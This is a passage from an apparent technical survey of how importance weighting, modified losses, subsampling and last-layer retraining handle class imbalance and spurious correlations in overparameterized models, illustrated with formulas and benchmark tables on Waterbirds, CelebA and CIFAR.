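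In *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026) average linear models fitted with different degrees of importance weighting. They fit one model for each power of the weights from 0 (unweighted) to 1 (fully weighted), in steps of 0.1, and set each model's share of the average using a criterion that needs test inputs but not their labels. If the linear model is misspecified, the average predicts as well as the best possible mixture of the candidates as the sample grows. If the linear model is correct, a penalty that grows with the sample shifts the average towards the unweighted model.

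In simulations with a misspecified model, unweighted least squares did well when data were scarce and noisy, and stronger weighting became more competitive as the noise fell. Zhang and colleagues also used birth records from 2016 to predict the weights of American babies born in 2024. The table shows how much each method's squared error exceeded that of the best method in each run, in kg², averaged over 1,000 runs.

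| Training births | Unweighted | Full weighting | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0112 | 0.0142 | 0.0103 |
| 100 | 0.0026 | 0.0035 | 0.0022 |
| 150 | 0.0011 | 0.0018 | 0.0008 |
| 200 | 0.0009 | 0.0010 | 0.0005 |

Full weighting did worse than no weighting at every sample size, though by 200 births the difference was only about 0.0001 kg². Capping the weights at their 90th percentile barely helped. The method has so far been developed only for linear models with squared loss, and the theory assumes a bounded density ratio.

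Weights are also useful after training, for comparing models. Importance-weighted cross-validation multiplies each held-out loss by its density ratio, which gives a nearly unbiased estimate of test error under covariate shift. But Kimura and Hino note that weighted estimates were consistently too low in some experiments.

### Why spurious correlations are a different problem

Ge and colleagues argue that their setting increasingly resembles practice because large networks can represent almost any relationship. If so, ERM should be enough for Waterbirds, since a ResNet50 can surely represent the difference between a gull and a sparrow. But the theory also assumes that $p(y|x)$ stays the same and that the data single out one best model, and subpopulation shift can break both assumptions.

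Changing the group proportions can change $p(y|x)$ when the input doesn't fully determine the label. In the Waterbirds training set, 1,057 of the 1,241 birds on water are waterbirds, so if a bird on a water background is too blurred to recognize, guessing "waterbird" is right about 85% of the time. In a population with equal groups, the same guess is right half the time. A model that has learned the training probabilities perfectly will rely on the background for such pictures, and more data with the same group proportions won't change that.

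Group weights can correct this because they depend on the label as well as the input. Class weights also depend on the label, so the argument about covariate shift can't explain why they lost their effect in Byrd and Lipton's experiment on cat and dog images with flipped labels.

Even if every picture shows the bird clearly, the training data may contain little information about which feature matters. Consider a correctly specified linear regression with two features, one for the bird and one for the background. Each equals 1 or −1 equally often, and they agree in 95% of training examples. The trace in the error formula of Ge and colleagues is 2 without a shift, 10.5 if the features agree in half the test examples, and 20 if they always disagree. Giving the agreeing and disagreeing examples equal total weight leaves all three figures unchanged, because there are still just as few examples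 in which the features disagree. If the features agreed in every training example, the trace would be infinite and no amount of data would be enough to determine which one to use.

This problem is harder for an overparameterized network. The theorem requires an invertible Fisher information matrix and a unique minimum of the training loss, and Ge and colleagues leave other cases to future work. ResNet50 does not meet these conditions on Waterbirds, because it can fit the training images either by recognizing the bird or by using the background and memorizing the exceptions. Which of these it learns depends on the network's implicit bias, its pretraining and any regularization.

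## Can a different loss function make weights count?

Wang and colleagues argued that importance weighting fails because of the exponential tail of the logistic loss, not because of overparameterization. They replaced this tail with one that falls more slowly and proved that the weights then affect the final linear classifier however long training lasts. Other researchers kept the exponential tail but changed the margin that the loss requires for each class. Both changes can outperform weighted cross-entropy in networks that fit all their training data, but the linear theory only roughly predicts which correction works best.

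### A tail that falls more slowly

Wang and colleagues' loss has an ordinary shape at small margins and a power of the margin at large ones. In their experiments, an example with margin $m$ had the loss

$$\ell(m)=\begin{cases}\log(1+e^{-m})/\log(1+e^{-1}) & \text{if } m<1,\\ 1/m^{\alpha} & \text{if } m\ge 1,\end{cases}$$

where $\alpha>0$ sets how fast the tail falls. With $\alpha=1$, an example with a margin of 10 contributes four times as much to the gradient as one with a margin of 20. If the parameters double, the margins become 20 and 40, and the ratio is still four. With an exponential tail, it would keep growing.

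If a linear model can separate the classes, gradient descent on this loss tends towards the direction

$$\hat\theta_\alpha=\arg\min_{\|\theta\|=1}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{w_i}{(y_i\,\theta\cdot x_i)^{\alpha}},\qquad\text{with every margin } y_i\,\theta\cdot x_i \text{ positive.}$$

The weights $w_i$ stay in the formula, so an example with a larger weight tends to get a larger margin. The starting point and the shape of the loss at small margins do not affect the limit.

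The positive example at $x=1$ again has a weight of 100, and the negative example at $x=-1$ has a weight of 1. The model $ax+b$ gives them margins of $u=a+b$ and $v=a-b$. With $\alpha=1$, training minimizes $100/u+1/v$ while $u^2+v^2$ stays fixed. At the minimum, $100/u^3=1/v^3$, so $u$ is $\sqrt[3]{100}$, or about 4.6, times as large as $v$. The boundary therefore converges to about −0.65, whereas with the exponential tail it gradually returns to 0.

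### A weight of 1,000 for a tenfold imbalance

The cube root means that the usual weights are too small. Wang and colleagues studied label shift in which the majority class has $\tau$ times as many training examples as the minority, but both classes are equally common in the test data. Importance weighting would give minority examples a weight of $\tau$. For $\alpha=1$, they proved a bound on test error for weights between $\tau^3/2$ and $2\tau^3$, and the bound falls to zero if the classes are far enough apart. With $\tau=10$, the weight should be about 1,000 rather than 10.

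A rough calculation explains the cube. When features far outnumber examples, the training inputs are almost perpendicular, so the model can set each example's margin almost independently. A minority example with weight $w$ then gets a margin about $w^{1/3}$ times that of a majority example, as in the two-point case. The parameter vector is a sum of training examples, each multiplied by roughly its margin, so the two classes contribute equally when $w^{1/3}=\tau$, or $w=\tau^3$. The same reasoning gives $w=\tau^4$ for $\alpha=2$.

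The tail matters only when the weights are unequal, since with equal weights the calculation gives every example the same margin. This agrees with a more general result by Lai and Muthukumar (2023), who showed in *General Loss Functions Lead to (Approximate) Interpolation in High Dimensions* that gradient descent on many convex losses ends near the squared-loss solution.

The max-margin classifier also gives nearly equal margins in this setting, so the majority dominates it. Wang and colleagues proved that it misclassifies at least one eighth of a balanced test set if the imbalance is severe enough for the class separation and number of examples. In some of these cases, the error of a classifier trained with the weighted polynomial loss falls to zero as the number of features grows.

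Both theorems assume that the two classes form clusters whose centres lie in perpendicular directions, and that the number of features is at least of order $n^3$. One of the paper's experiments uses 4,400 images, which makes $n^3$ about 85 billion. In a simulation with 100 examples and a million features, the weight $\tau^3$ gave the lowest error at every level of imbalance tested, though the ordinary weight $\tau$ also did well when the imbalance was mild.

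### Tests on networks that fit every example

Wang and colleagues trained Byrd and Lipton's convolutional network on 4,000 cats and 400 dogs from CIFAR-10. They also trained a ResNet50 on 2% of CelebA, where the smallest group had 33 images. Both test sets were balanced. The table shows the average percentage test accuracy over ten runs with $\alpha=1$, with standard errors of at most 0.9 points. The larger weights are the ordinary ones raised to the power 1.5 on CIFAR-10 and 2 on CelebA, the highest powers that allowed stable training.

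| Training | Weights | CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | CIFAR-10, polynomial | CelebA, cross-entropy | CelebA, polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To a perfect fit | none | 60.5 | 56.4 | 79.6 | 78.5 |
| To a perfect fit | ordinary | 57.8 | 60.4 | 79.3 | 80.7 |
| To a perfect fit | larger | 57.4 | 63.0 | 78.7 | 82.7 |
| Early stopping | ordinary | 62.5 | 63.4 | 84.9 | 84.0 |
| Early stopping | larger | 61.2 | 63.5 | 85.1 | 85.9 |

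In networks trained until they fit their training data perfectly, weights improved results with the polynomial loss but not with cross-entropy, as the theory predicts. On CIFAR-10, part of that gain only made up for the polynomial loss being 4.1 points worse than cross-entropy without weights. The best polynomial-loss result still beat the best cross-entropy result by 2.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.1 points on CelebA.

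Early stopping was about as effective as changing the loss. Weighted cross-entropy with early stopping came within a point of the best fully trained model that used the polynomial loss on CIFAR-10, and beat it by more than two points on CelebA. The polynomial loss is therefore most useful when training has to continue until the model fits the training data perfectly.

### Larger margins for rare classes

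Cao, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss*, kept cross-entropy but demanded a larger margin from rare classes. Their starting point was a bound on each class's test error, which shrinks as the class's margin $\gamma_j$ or its number of examples $n_j$ grows. For two equally important classes, the main part of the bound is proportional to

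$$\frac{1}{\gamma_1\sqrt{n_1}}+\frac{1}{\gamma_2\sqrt{n_2}}.$$

Shifting the boundary without turning it increases one margin and decreases the other by the same amount, so $\gamma_1+\gamma_2$ stays constant. Under this constraint, the sum in the generalization bound is smallest when each margin $\gamma_j$ is proportional to $n_j^{-1/4}$. The LDAM loss therefore subtracts $C/n_y^{1/4}$ from the score of the correct class $y$ before computing cross-entropy, where the user tunes the constant $C$.

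A fixed subtraction would become negligible if the scores could grow without limit. Cao and colleagues prevented this by scaling the last layer's features and weight vectors to length 1. They also used an L2 penalty and combined LDAM with deferred reweighting, which trains with equal weights until the learning rate drops and then applies class weights.

Deferred weights helped even with ordinary cross-entropy. On iNaturalist 2018, a collection of 437,513 photographs of 8,142 species, they lowered the error from 42.9% to 36.3%. LDAM reached 35.4% without weights and 32.0% with deferred weights. Cao and colleagues found that networks trained first with equal weights learned better features than networks weighted from the start, but they could not fully explain why deferring the weights worked.

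### Adding to scores or multiplying them

*Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (2020) derives a different correction from the class frequencies. If $\pi_y$ is the share of class $y$ in the training data and only the class frequencies change, then for a balanced test set

$$p_{te}(y|x)\;\propto\;\frac{p_{tr}(y|x)}{\pi_y}.$$

Dividing a probability by $\pi_y$ means subtracting $\log\pi_y$ from the class's score, or logit. A user can do this after training, or add $\log\pi_y$ to each score in the training loss so that the network learns scores suited to balanced data. With unlimited data, minimizing this loss also minimizes the balanced error.

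Kini and colleagues combined such offsets with weights and multipliers in their vector-scaling loss. For two classes, it is

$$\ell=w_y\log\left(1+e^{\iota_y}e^{-\Delta_y m}\right)\;\approx\;e^{-(\Delta_y m-\iota_y-\log w_y)}\quad\text{at large margins,}$$

where $\iota_y$ is the offset and $\Delta_y$ the multiplier for class $y$. Let $R$ be the length of the parameter vector and $\bar m=m/R$ the margin after removing that length. The exponent is then

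$$-R\left(\Delta_y\bar m-\frac{\iota_y+\log w_y}{R}\right).$$

As training makes $R$ grow, the fraction shrinks to zero, so the offset and the weight disappear and only the multiplier remains. Training therefore approaches the classifier that maximizes the minimum of $\Delta_y\bar m$, which requires a larger margin for a class with a smaller multiplier. In the two-point example, a multiplier of ½ for the positive class and 1 for the negative class gives margins in the ratio 2:1 and a boundary at −0.33.

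An offset applied after training does not fade, because no further training can undo it. It changes only the bias term, so it shifts the boundary without rotating it. For a 10:1 imbalance, the standard offset is $\log 10\approx2.3$, which does little if the model's scores differ by hundreds.

Early in training, when all scores are still near zero, a small multiplier acts like a small weight and slows learning of the rare class it is meant to help. Kini and colleagues added offsets to counter this. On an imbalanced version of CIFAR-10, multipliers with offsets reached about 97% training accuracy after 200 epochs, compared with 93% for multipliers alone. By epoch 300 the two methods had almost the same balanced test accuracy, as expected if only the multipliers have a lasting effect.

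### What the majority gives up

A larger margin for the minority can hurt the majority. Lai and Muthukumar (2024), in *Sharp analysis of out-of-distribution error*, calculated the cost for a linear model with a spurious feature. The majority group has $n_+$ examples in which the feature agrees with the label, and the minority has $n_-$ in which it does not. The model fits every example exactly, with a target margin $k_+$ or $k_-$ for each group. If the core and spurious features are equally strong, the error of group $b$ is, up to constants,

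$$\exp\left(-\frac{C\,S^2}{d}\,e_b\right),\qquad e_b=\frac{n_b^2k_b^2}{n_+k_+^2+n_-k_-^2},$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $S$ is the total signal strength. The quantity $e_b$ acts like an effective number of examples for the group. With 190 majority and 10 minority examples, equal margins give 180.5 for the majority and 0.5 for the minority. Margins inversely proportional to group size give 9.5 for both, so the minority gains a factor of 19 and the majority loses the same factor. In simulations with these group sizes, increasing the minority's margin beyond that point made the majority the worst group.

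The analysis gives matching upper and lower bounds and requires on the order of $n^2$ features, not $n^3$. An L2 penalty changes only the constants in the bounds, although stronger penalties lowered the worst-group error in simulations.

For a 10:1 imbalance, margins inversely proportional to group size differ by a factor of 10, which agrees with the cubed weights of Wang and colleagues. LDAM's margins differ by a factor of only 1.8. Cao and colleagues held the direction of the boundary fixed, but in these high-dimensional models the margins also determine how much each group contributes to that direction.

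### An exact account of class imbalance

Mor and Carmon (2025), in *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance*, derived error formulas for data in which each class forms a Gaussian cluster. Suppose that two classes have a signal strength of 1 and that the model has no bias term. With $N_y$ minority and $N_k$ majority examples, the error of the max-margin classifier on the minority approaches

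$$Q\left(\sqrt{\frac{N_y}{1+N_k/N_y}}\right)$$

as the number of features grows, where $Q(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$. With the best margins, the error is $Q\big(1/\sqrt{1/N_y+1/N_k}\big)$. For ten minority examples, the formulas give:

| Majority examples | Minority error, max-margin | Minority error, best margins |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 100 | 17% | 0.13% |
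| 1,000 | 38% | 0.08% |

Extra majority data harms the minority under equal margins because noise from the majority examples dominates the classifier. With well-chosen margins, the extra data helps. Discarding majority examples can therefore improve a max-margin classifier in this model, but not one with the best margins.

Mor and Carmon also compared the corrections with each other. Adding offsets to the loss leads to the same limit as plain cross-entropy, but shifting the bias after training works well. If the model learns a bias, the best shift is proportional to the class sizes, not their logarithms. This shift beats margin adjustment when all classes have equal signal strength, but margin adjustment can be better when the rare classes have stronger signals.

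The way multipliers enter the loss also matters. Margin adjustment multiplies every difference between the correct class's score and another score by the same factor. *Importance Tempering* (2022) applies this idea to groups and reports higher worst-group accuracy in overparameterized networks. Class-dependent temperature (CDT), which Kini and colleagues used for problems with many classes, instead multiplies each class's score by a factor specific to that class. Mor and Carmon proved that CDT can leave some class with an error near 50% in cases where margin adjustment has almost no error. With two classes and a separate score for each, training with CDT converges to the ordinary max-margin classifier.

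### Where networks depart from the linear theory

Wang and colleagues tested most of these corrections on their cat-and-dog dataset, tuning each one and training the models until they fit the training data perfectly. For the polynomial loss, this time they also tuned $\alpha$ and the power of the weights.

| Method | Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 60.5 ± 0.8 |
| Weighted cross-entropy | 57.8 ± 0.4 |
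| LDAM | 58.7 ± 1.6 |
| CDT (multipliers) | 60.2 ± 1.6 |
| Logit-adjusted loss (offsets) | 66.9 ± 2.1 |
| Vector scaling, settings near the published range | 58.6 ± 1.4 |
| Vector scaling, wider search | 69.3 ± 0.9 |
| Polynomial loss, cubed weights | 67.3 ± 0.8 |

The polynomial loss beat weighted cross-entropy by more than nine points, but vector scaling did slightly better after a wider search. Linear theory predicts that the effect of offsets fades and ranks multipliers above them, but here offsets added six points to plain cross-entropy, while multipliers alone (CDT) added nothing. The best offset was three times the standard one, or $\log 1000\approx6.9$. The influence of such an offset fades only logarithmically, so it may have lasted until training ended. CDT's failure would fit Mor and Carmon's result for two classes if the network had a separate score for each class.

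Kini and colleagues also found that offsets worked better than multipliers on all four of their imbalanced versions of CIFAR. When half the CIFAR-10 classes had a hundredth as many images as the rest, balanced accuracy was 62.7% for cross-entropy, 67.3% for weighted cross-entropy, 73.3% for CDT, 78.2% for logit adjustment and 79.1% for vector scaling. They tuned on the test images, so these figures are optimistic, and vector scaling was almost bound to score at least as well as CDT and logit adjustment because it includes both as special cases.

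On Waterbirds, the ranking of the methods matched the theory. After 300 epochs, worst-group accuracy was 68.1% with cross-entropy, 70.1% with offsets, 75.4% with multipliers and 76.7% with both. Group DRO reached 75.2%, and adding multipliers raised it to 79.9%. All of these results are below the 86.0% that group DRO reached with early stopping in 2019.

The results on the small CelebA sample also favour combining a new loss with group DRO:

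| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 79.6 | 43.1 ± 2.9 |
| Weighted cross-entropy | 79.3 | 43.1 ± 2.9 |
| Vector scaling | 82.6 | 51.3 ± 1.5 |
| Weighted polynomial loss | 82.4 | 53.3 ± 1.5 |
| Group DRO, cross-entropy | 84.8 | 60.4 ± 2.4 |
| Group DRO, vector scaling | 83.2 | 58.2 ± 2.0 |
| Group DRO, polynomial loss | 86.7 | 66.5 ± 1.9 |

Group DRO gained 17 points here even with cross-entropy, although it had gained nothing on the full dataset in the 2019 experiments without strong regularization. Subsampling reached 72.1%, more than any method in the table, but with a standard error of 8.6 points.

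### Later tests

Later work supports logit adjustment more clearly than the other corrections. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) compares it with balanced resampling on a version of CIFAR-100 in which the largest class has 100 times as many images as the smallest. With the same image augmentation, logit adjustment raised accuracy on rare classes from 18.2% to 26.1% and overall accuracy from 45.8% to 47.2%. Combining logit adjustment with balanced resampling raised accuracy on rare classes to 31.4% but lowered overall accuracy to 45.0%.

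The training frequencies are not always the right basis for the offset. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) instead uses the class frequencies implied by the trained model's predictions. This improved existing methods by 0.2 to 1.7 points on two large imbalanced image datasets, so those methods had left some class bias uncorrected. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) questions the assumption that images within each class have the same distribution in training and testing, because a rare class may have too few training images to represent its test images.

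Mor and Carmon tested their theory on non-Gaussian data. Its main predictions held for kernel classifiers on imbalanced CIFAR-10, but only partly for fine-tuned CLIP, a pretrained image network. With CLIP, CDT did about as well as margin adjustment but was more sensitive to its settings. To explain the mismatch, they suggest that the networks had not trained long enough to reach the limit, and that the theory leaves out how a loss changes the features a network learns.

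They also warn against applying results on class imbalance to spurious correlations. An earlier theorem shows that, in some Gaussian models with a spurious feature, no method that fits all the training data can generalize well, whatever loss it uses. Their own results suggest that this limit does not apply to class imbalance.

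## Do balanced data or a retrained last layer work where weighting fails?

Weighted and modified losses keep every training example, whereas two simpler remedies change which examples the model, or part of it, has to fit. Subsampling deletes examples from the larger groups. Last-layer retraining keeps the features an ERM network has learned and refits only its final classifier on balanced data. Both have come close to group DRO on several benchmarks, but part of last-layer retraining's success comes from extra examples with group labels.

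### Why deletion differs from a small weight

The theorems on vanishing weights do not cover deletion, because the model no longer has to fit a deleted example. Suppose that 1,000 majority examples are scattered around −10 on a line and 10 minority examples around 10. In each class, the probability that an example lies more than $r$ from the centre in a given direction is $\frac12e^{-r}$. The max-margin boundary lies halfway between the two classes' closest examples. Because the majority has 100 times as many examples, its closest example to the minority typically lies $\log 100\approx4.6$ further from its class's centre than the minority's closest example does from its own. This moves the boundary about 2.3 towards the minority and makes the minority's error about ten times what it would be if the boundary were at 0. No positive weights can move the boundary back, but discarding 990 random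 majority examples returns it to about 0 on average.

The effect depends on how often extreme examples occur. If the scatter followed a standard normal distribution, the boundary would shift by only about 0.85. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that balancing the groups by deleting examples lowers the worst-group error of a max-margin classifier when the data have heavy tails.

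### Subsampling against reweighting and group DRO

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared ERM, Just Train Twice and group DRO with four ways of balancing the data. They subsampled or reweighted either classes or groups, where reweighting meant drawing examples from the smaller classes or groups more often. For each method, they tried 50 random combinations of settings and ran each combination five times. They chose the settings and the epoch by worst-group accuracy on the validation set.

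The table shows worst-group test accuracy in per cent. The last column gives the average with only a weak L2 penalty and no early stopping.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average | Average, weak regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 | 64.1 |
| Just Train Twice | 75.6 | 85.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 | 64.2 |
| Class reweighting | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 | 69.7 |
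| Class subsampling | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 | 61.1 |
| Group reweighting | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 | 66.4 |
| Group subsampling | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 | 77.3 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 | 70.2 |

Group subsampling discarded more than 95% of the images on Waterbirds and CelebA, yet its average was within two points of group DRO's. An epoch took 5 minutes instead of 39. The three methods that used group labels in training differed significantly only on MultiNLI, where group DRO led by more than eight points. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that negation words help with only a small part of that dataset, so a classifier still needs many other features. Subsampling leaves 9,126 of 206,175 sentence pairs to learn them from.

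The difference between deletion and reweighting was much clearer without regularization. Removing it cost group subsampling 1.5 points and group reweighting 12.0, which left reweighting only 2.3 points ahead of ERM, as the linear theory predicts. Group DRO stayed about six points ahead, so it did not collapse to the ERM solution.

The ERM results exceed those of 2019 by 32 points on CelebA and 22 on Waterbirds, probably because the hyperparameter search was wider and included the learning rate and batch size. Group subsampling improved on this stronger baseline by six points on CelebA and four on Waterbirds.

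Deleting examples to balance only the classes can make results worse. On Waterbirds, this shrinks the landbird class from 3,682 pictures to 1,113, which leaves about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water. Class subsampling did worst on CivilComments, ten points below ERM. LaBonte and colleagues found in 2024 that the right way to balance classes differed between datasets.

Reweighting with early stopping partly resembles subsampling, because the run stops before the network has trained on all the majority examples. On Waterbirds, the best reweighted network stopped after three epochs, having trained on each waterbird on land about 64 times but never on about a third of the landbirds on land. The resemblance is weaker on CelebA, where the formula from Idrissi and colleagues implies that the network trains on more than 80% of the majority examples in three epochs. They state 44% for three epochs,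 but their formula gives that figure after one.

### Can any method profit from the discarded data?

Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2022), in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, proved a limit that applies to every algorithm. Inputs lie between 0 and 1, and each class has a probability density that changes gradually from one input to the next. One class is rare in training, but both are equally common in the test data. The excess error is the amount by which a classifier's test error exceeds the lowest possible one. For any algorithm, some pair of densities leads to an expected excess error of at least

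$$\frac{1}{600\,n_{min}^{1/3}},$$

where $n_{min}$ is the number of minority examples. The number of majority examples does not appear. To classify an input, an algorithm has to judge which class is denser there, and even unlimited majority data reveals only one of the two densities.

The cube root comes from estimating a density with a histogram. Bins of width $h$ blur the density by an amount proportional to $h$, while sampling error is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_{min}h}$. The two are equal at $h=n_{min}^{-1/3}$, which makes the total error proportional to $n_{min}^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as many minority examples. A histogram classifier trained on undersampled data achieves this rate, which makes undersampling optimal up to a constant factor.

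With that constant and 56 minority examples, the lower bound is an excess error of 0.04 percentage points, so the theorem does not rule out large practical gains from the majority data. It also describes the worst case over all gradually changing densities. If an algorithm can rely on more structure, the majority data become useful, as they do with the best margins in Mor and Carmon's Gaussian model.

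Chatterji and colleagues proved a similar result for two groups that share the same $p(y|x)$ but have different inputs. Undersampling is optimal only if the groups' inputs barely overlap, because majority examples in the overlap can also be used to learn the minority's labels.

Real images contain some of this extra structure. In published results they collected for tenfold class imbalance, undersampling reached 84.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 53.1% on CIFAR-100, compared with 87.8% and 59.5% for the best method. Their own experiment with two CIFAR-10 classes matched the theory more closely. Adding minority images raised accuracy sharply, while adding majority images helped only marginally.

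### Weights that fall almost to zero

Dynamic importance weighting, introduced in 2020, re-estimates the weights throughout training with the help of a small labelled sample from the test distribution. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators*, describe the original and a faster version. In its simplest form, each training step has four parts:

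1. Draw a batch of training examples and a batch from the test-like sample.
2. Compute the network's loss on every example.
3. Adjust the training weights so that the weighted training losses are distributed like the losses on the test-like sample.
4. Update the network using the weighted loss.

The original solves the third part exactly for every batch. The new version usually takes one small step from the previous weights, which cuts the time per epoch on ImageNet from 5.7 hours to about 16 minutes.

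Label noise is a favourable case for this method. If 40% of training labels are wrong but all test labels are right, the ideal weight is about 1.7 for a correctly labelled image and zero for a mislabelled one. Fang and colleagues found that the estimated weights of mislabelled CIFAR-10 images were close to zero. Weights this small nearly remove the images from training, so the theorems about positive weights are of little use for predicting the results of training of ordinary length. The table shows test accuracy in per cent with 40% wrong labels, averaged over the last ten of 400 epochs.

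| Weights | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 62.9 | 62.9 | 38.7 |
| Random | 73.5 | 82.7 | 53.6 |
| Dynamic, original | 89.6 | 85.4 | 61.4 |
| Dynamic, accelerated (one of four variants) | 89.2 | 87.1 | 63.4 |

Near-zero weights on the wrong labels cannot explain the whole gain. Random weights, with negative draws set to zero, produced 20 of the 24 points gained on CIFAR-10, although they contain no information about which labels are wrong. Such weights probably make memorization harder. The estimated weights added four points over random weights on CIFAR-10, ten on CIFAR-100 and 16 on Fashion-MNIST.

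Class imbalance is a harder test because the ideal weights are all positive. On a version of Fashion-MNIST where half the classes had one-fiftieth as many images as the others, the original method reached 78.1% accuracy and the new variants reached between 76.9% and 77.9%. Fang and colleagues report no result for equal weights in this experiment, so it does not show whether weighting helped.

### Retraining only the last layer

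A classification network turns an input into a list of features, and its last layer combines these linearly into class scores. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found that ERM networks often learn the right features but give the spurious ones too much influence in the last layer. An ERM network trained on Waterbirds had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%, but 93.7% when the same birds appeared on a plain grey background. A network trained without any waterbirds on land or landbirds on water reached 94% on grey, compared with 38.4% on the ordinary test pictures.

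Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), has three steps:

1. Train the whole network by ERM, without group labels.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Fit a new linear classifier, by logistic regression with an L1 penalty, to held-out examples with equal numbers from every group.

The L1 penalty sets many of the classifier's parameters to exactly zero, so it drops irrelevant features. Kirichenko and colleagues took the held-out examples from the validation set and averaged ten classifiers fitted to different balanced subsets. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent. The group DRO figures come from earlier papers.

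| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| Last layer refitted on balanced training data | 90.2 | 80.7 | 71.5 | 58.0 |
| Same, but features learned without the minority groups | 89.9 | 89.0 | 73.0 | 66.5 |
| DFR, balanced held-out data | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
| Spread Spurious Attribute | 89.0 | 89.8 | 76.6 | 69.9 |
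| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

DFR beat group DRO or came within about a point of it on three datasets, and trailed it by three points on MultiNLI. DFR's average accuracy was lower than ERM's by about four points on Waterbirds and CelebA, five on CivilComments and less than one on MultiNLI.

### The method or the extra labels?

DFR fits parameters to validation examples that group DRO uses only to choose settings, but it needs no group labels for the training set. Refitting on balanced training data instead removes the advantage of the extra examples and lowers worst-group accuracy by 3 to 12 points, with the largest drop on CivilComments.

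Held-out examples seem to give a better classifier because the network has not memorized them. Features of a memorized image can reveal its label even when features of a similar new image would not. The number of examples is not the main reason for this gap. CelebA's training set has 1,387 blond men and its validation set has only about 170, if they are equally rare there, yet the validation images gave the better classifier. The third row of the table also supports the memorization explanation. When Kirichenko and colleagues hid the minority groups during feature learning and used them only to refit the last layer, accuracy on CelebA rose from 80.7% to 89.0% without any extra data.

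Balanced, labelled data also helps without DFR. Fine-tuning a whole pretrained network on the balanced validation images alone gave a worst-group accuracy of 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA, only about four points below DFR. Spread Spurious Attribute, which uses the same labelled validation data to infer group labels for the training set, did better than DFR on two datasets and worse on the other two. Much of DFR's lead over ERM therefore comes from the labelled data, while its own advantages are simplicity and speed.

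### Better features or a better last layer?

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used DFR to find out what group DRO changes in a network. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% for ERM and 90.6% for group DRO with early stopping. After they refitted each model's last layer on the same balanced data, ERM reached 91.1% and group DRO 90.0%. Across six image and text datasets, neither group DRO nor any reweighting method beat ERM by more than one or two points after refitting.

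Group DRO's advantage thus came almost entirely from a better last layer. Refitting that layer did not improve the best group DRO models either, except on FMoW satellite images. The FMoW validation images came from the same later years as the test images, so refitting also adapted the model to those years.

Regularization also mostly benefited the last layer. On CelebA, ERM without an L2 penalty had the lowest worst-group accuracy before refitting the last layer and the highest afterwards. Early stopping also had little effect on the features. Late in training, a network may rely more on the spurious features without losing the useful ones.

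Pretraining had a much larger effect on the features. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet reached 88.2% on Waterbirds when Izmailov and colleagues fitted only a new last layer, and 92.9% when they first trained the whole network on Waterbirds. For ConvNext Large, a newer network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, the two figures were 94.0% and 94.3%. That larger version includes many of the Waterbirds species as classes, so Waterbirds is a poor test of whether a training method learns good features. Training the whole network on the target data mattered more on the other datasets.

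### Where retraining the last layer fails

A new last layer cannot use features that the network never learned. Without pretraining, DFR reached only 53.9% on Waterbirds but 85.0% on the much larger CelebA. Kirichenko and colleagues also built images with a simple digit in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. When the digit predicted the vehicle perfectly in training, the network learned too little about vehicles for refitting to recover high accuracy.

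DFR has done less well on medical images than on photos of birds and celebrities. On chest X-rays where a drain often means the patient has already been treated, Izmailov and colleagues found that DFR often could not improve on the original last layer. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert also tested DFR on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023), and found that it could help the worst group but remained susceptible to spurious correlations. Other methods also did better than DFR in Delzer and Bender's 2026 comparison, which used scarce data and strong correlations.

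### Why weights can matter again

DFR balances the held-out data by deleting examples, which wastes data. Weighting the examples instead can work because a linear classifier on frozen features has far fewer parameters than the whole network. If it has fewer features than examples and the classes overlap, it cannot fit every example, so the weights have a lasting effect.

Last-layer retraining doesn't always meet this condition. On Waterbirds, DFR retrains the last layer on about 500 balanced examples with 2,048 features each, so it needs regularization to limit the classifier. Without the L1 penalty, worst-group accuracy fell from 92.9% to 87.7%.

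Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, calculated the best class weights for a linear classifier with squared loss. In their model, each class forms a Gaussian cluster, and the number of features $d$ grows in proportion to the number of examples. The classical weight for the minority is $n_{maj}/n_{min}$. Their formula for equal errors in both classes simplifies to

$$\rho=\frac{n_{maj}-d/2}{n_{min}-d/2}.$$

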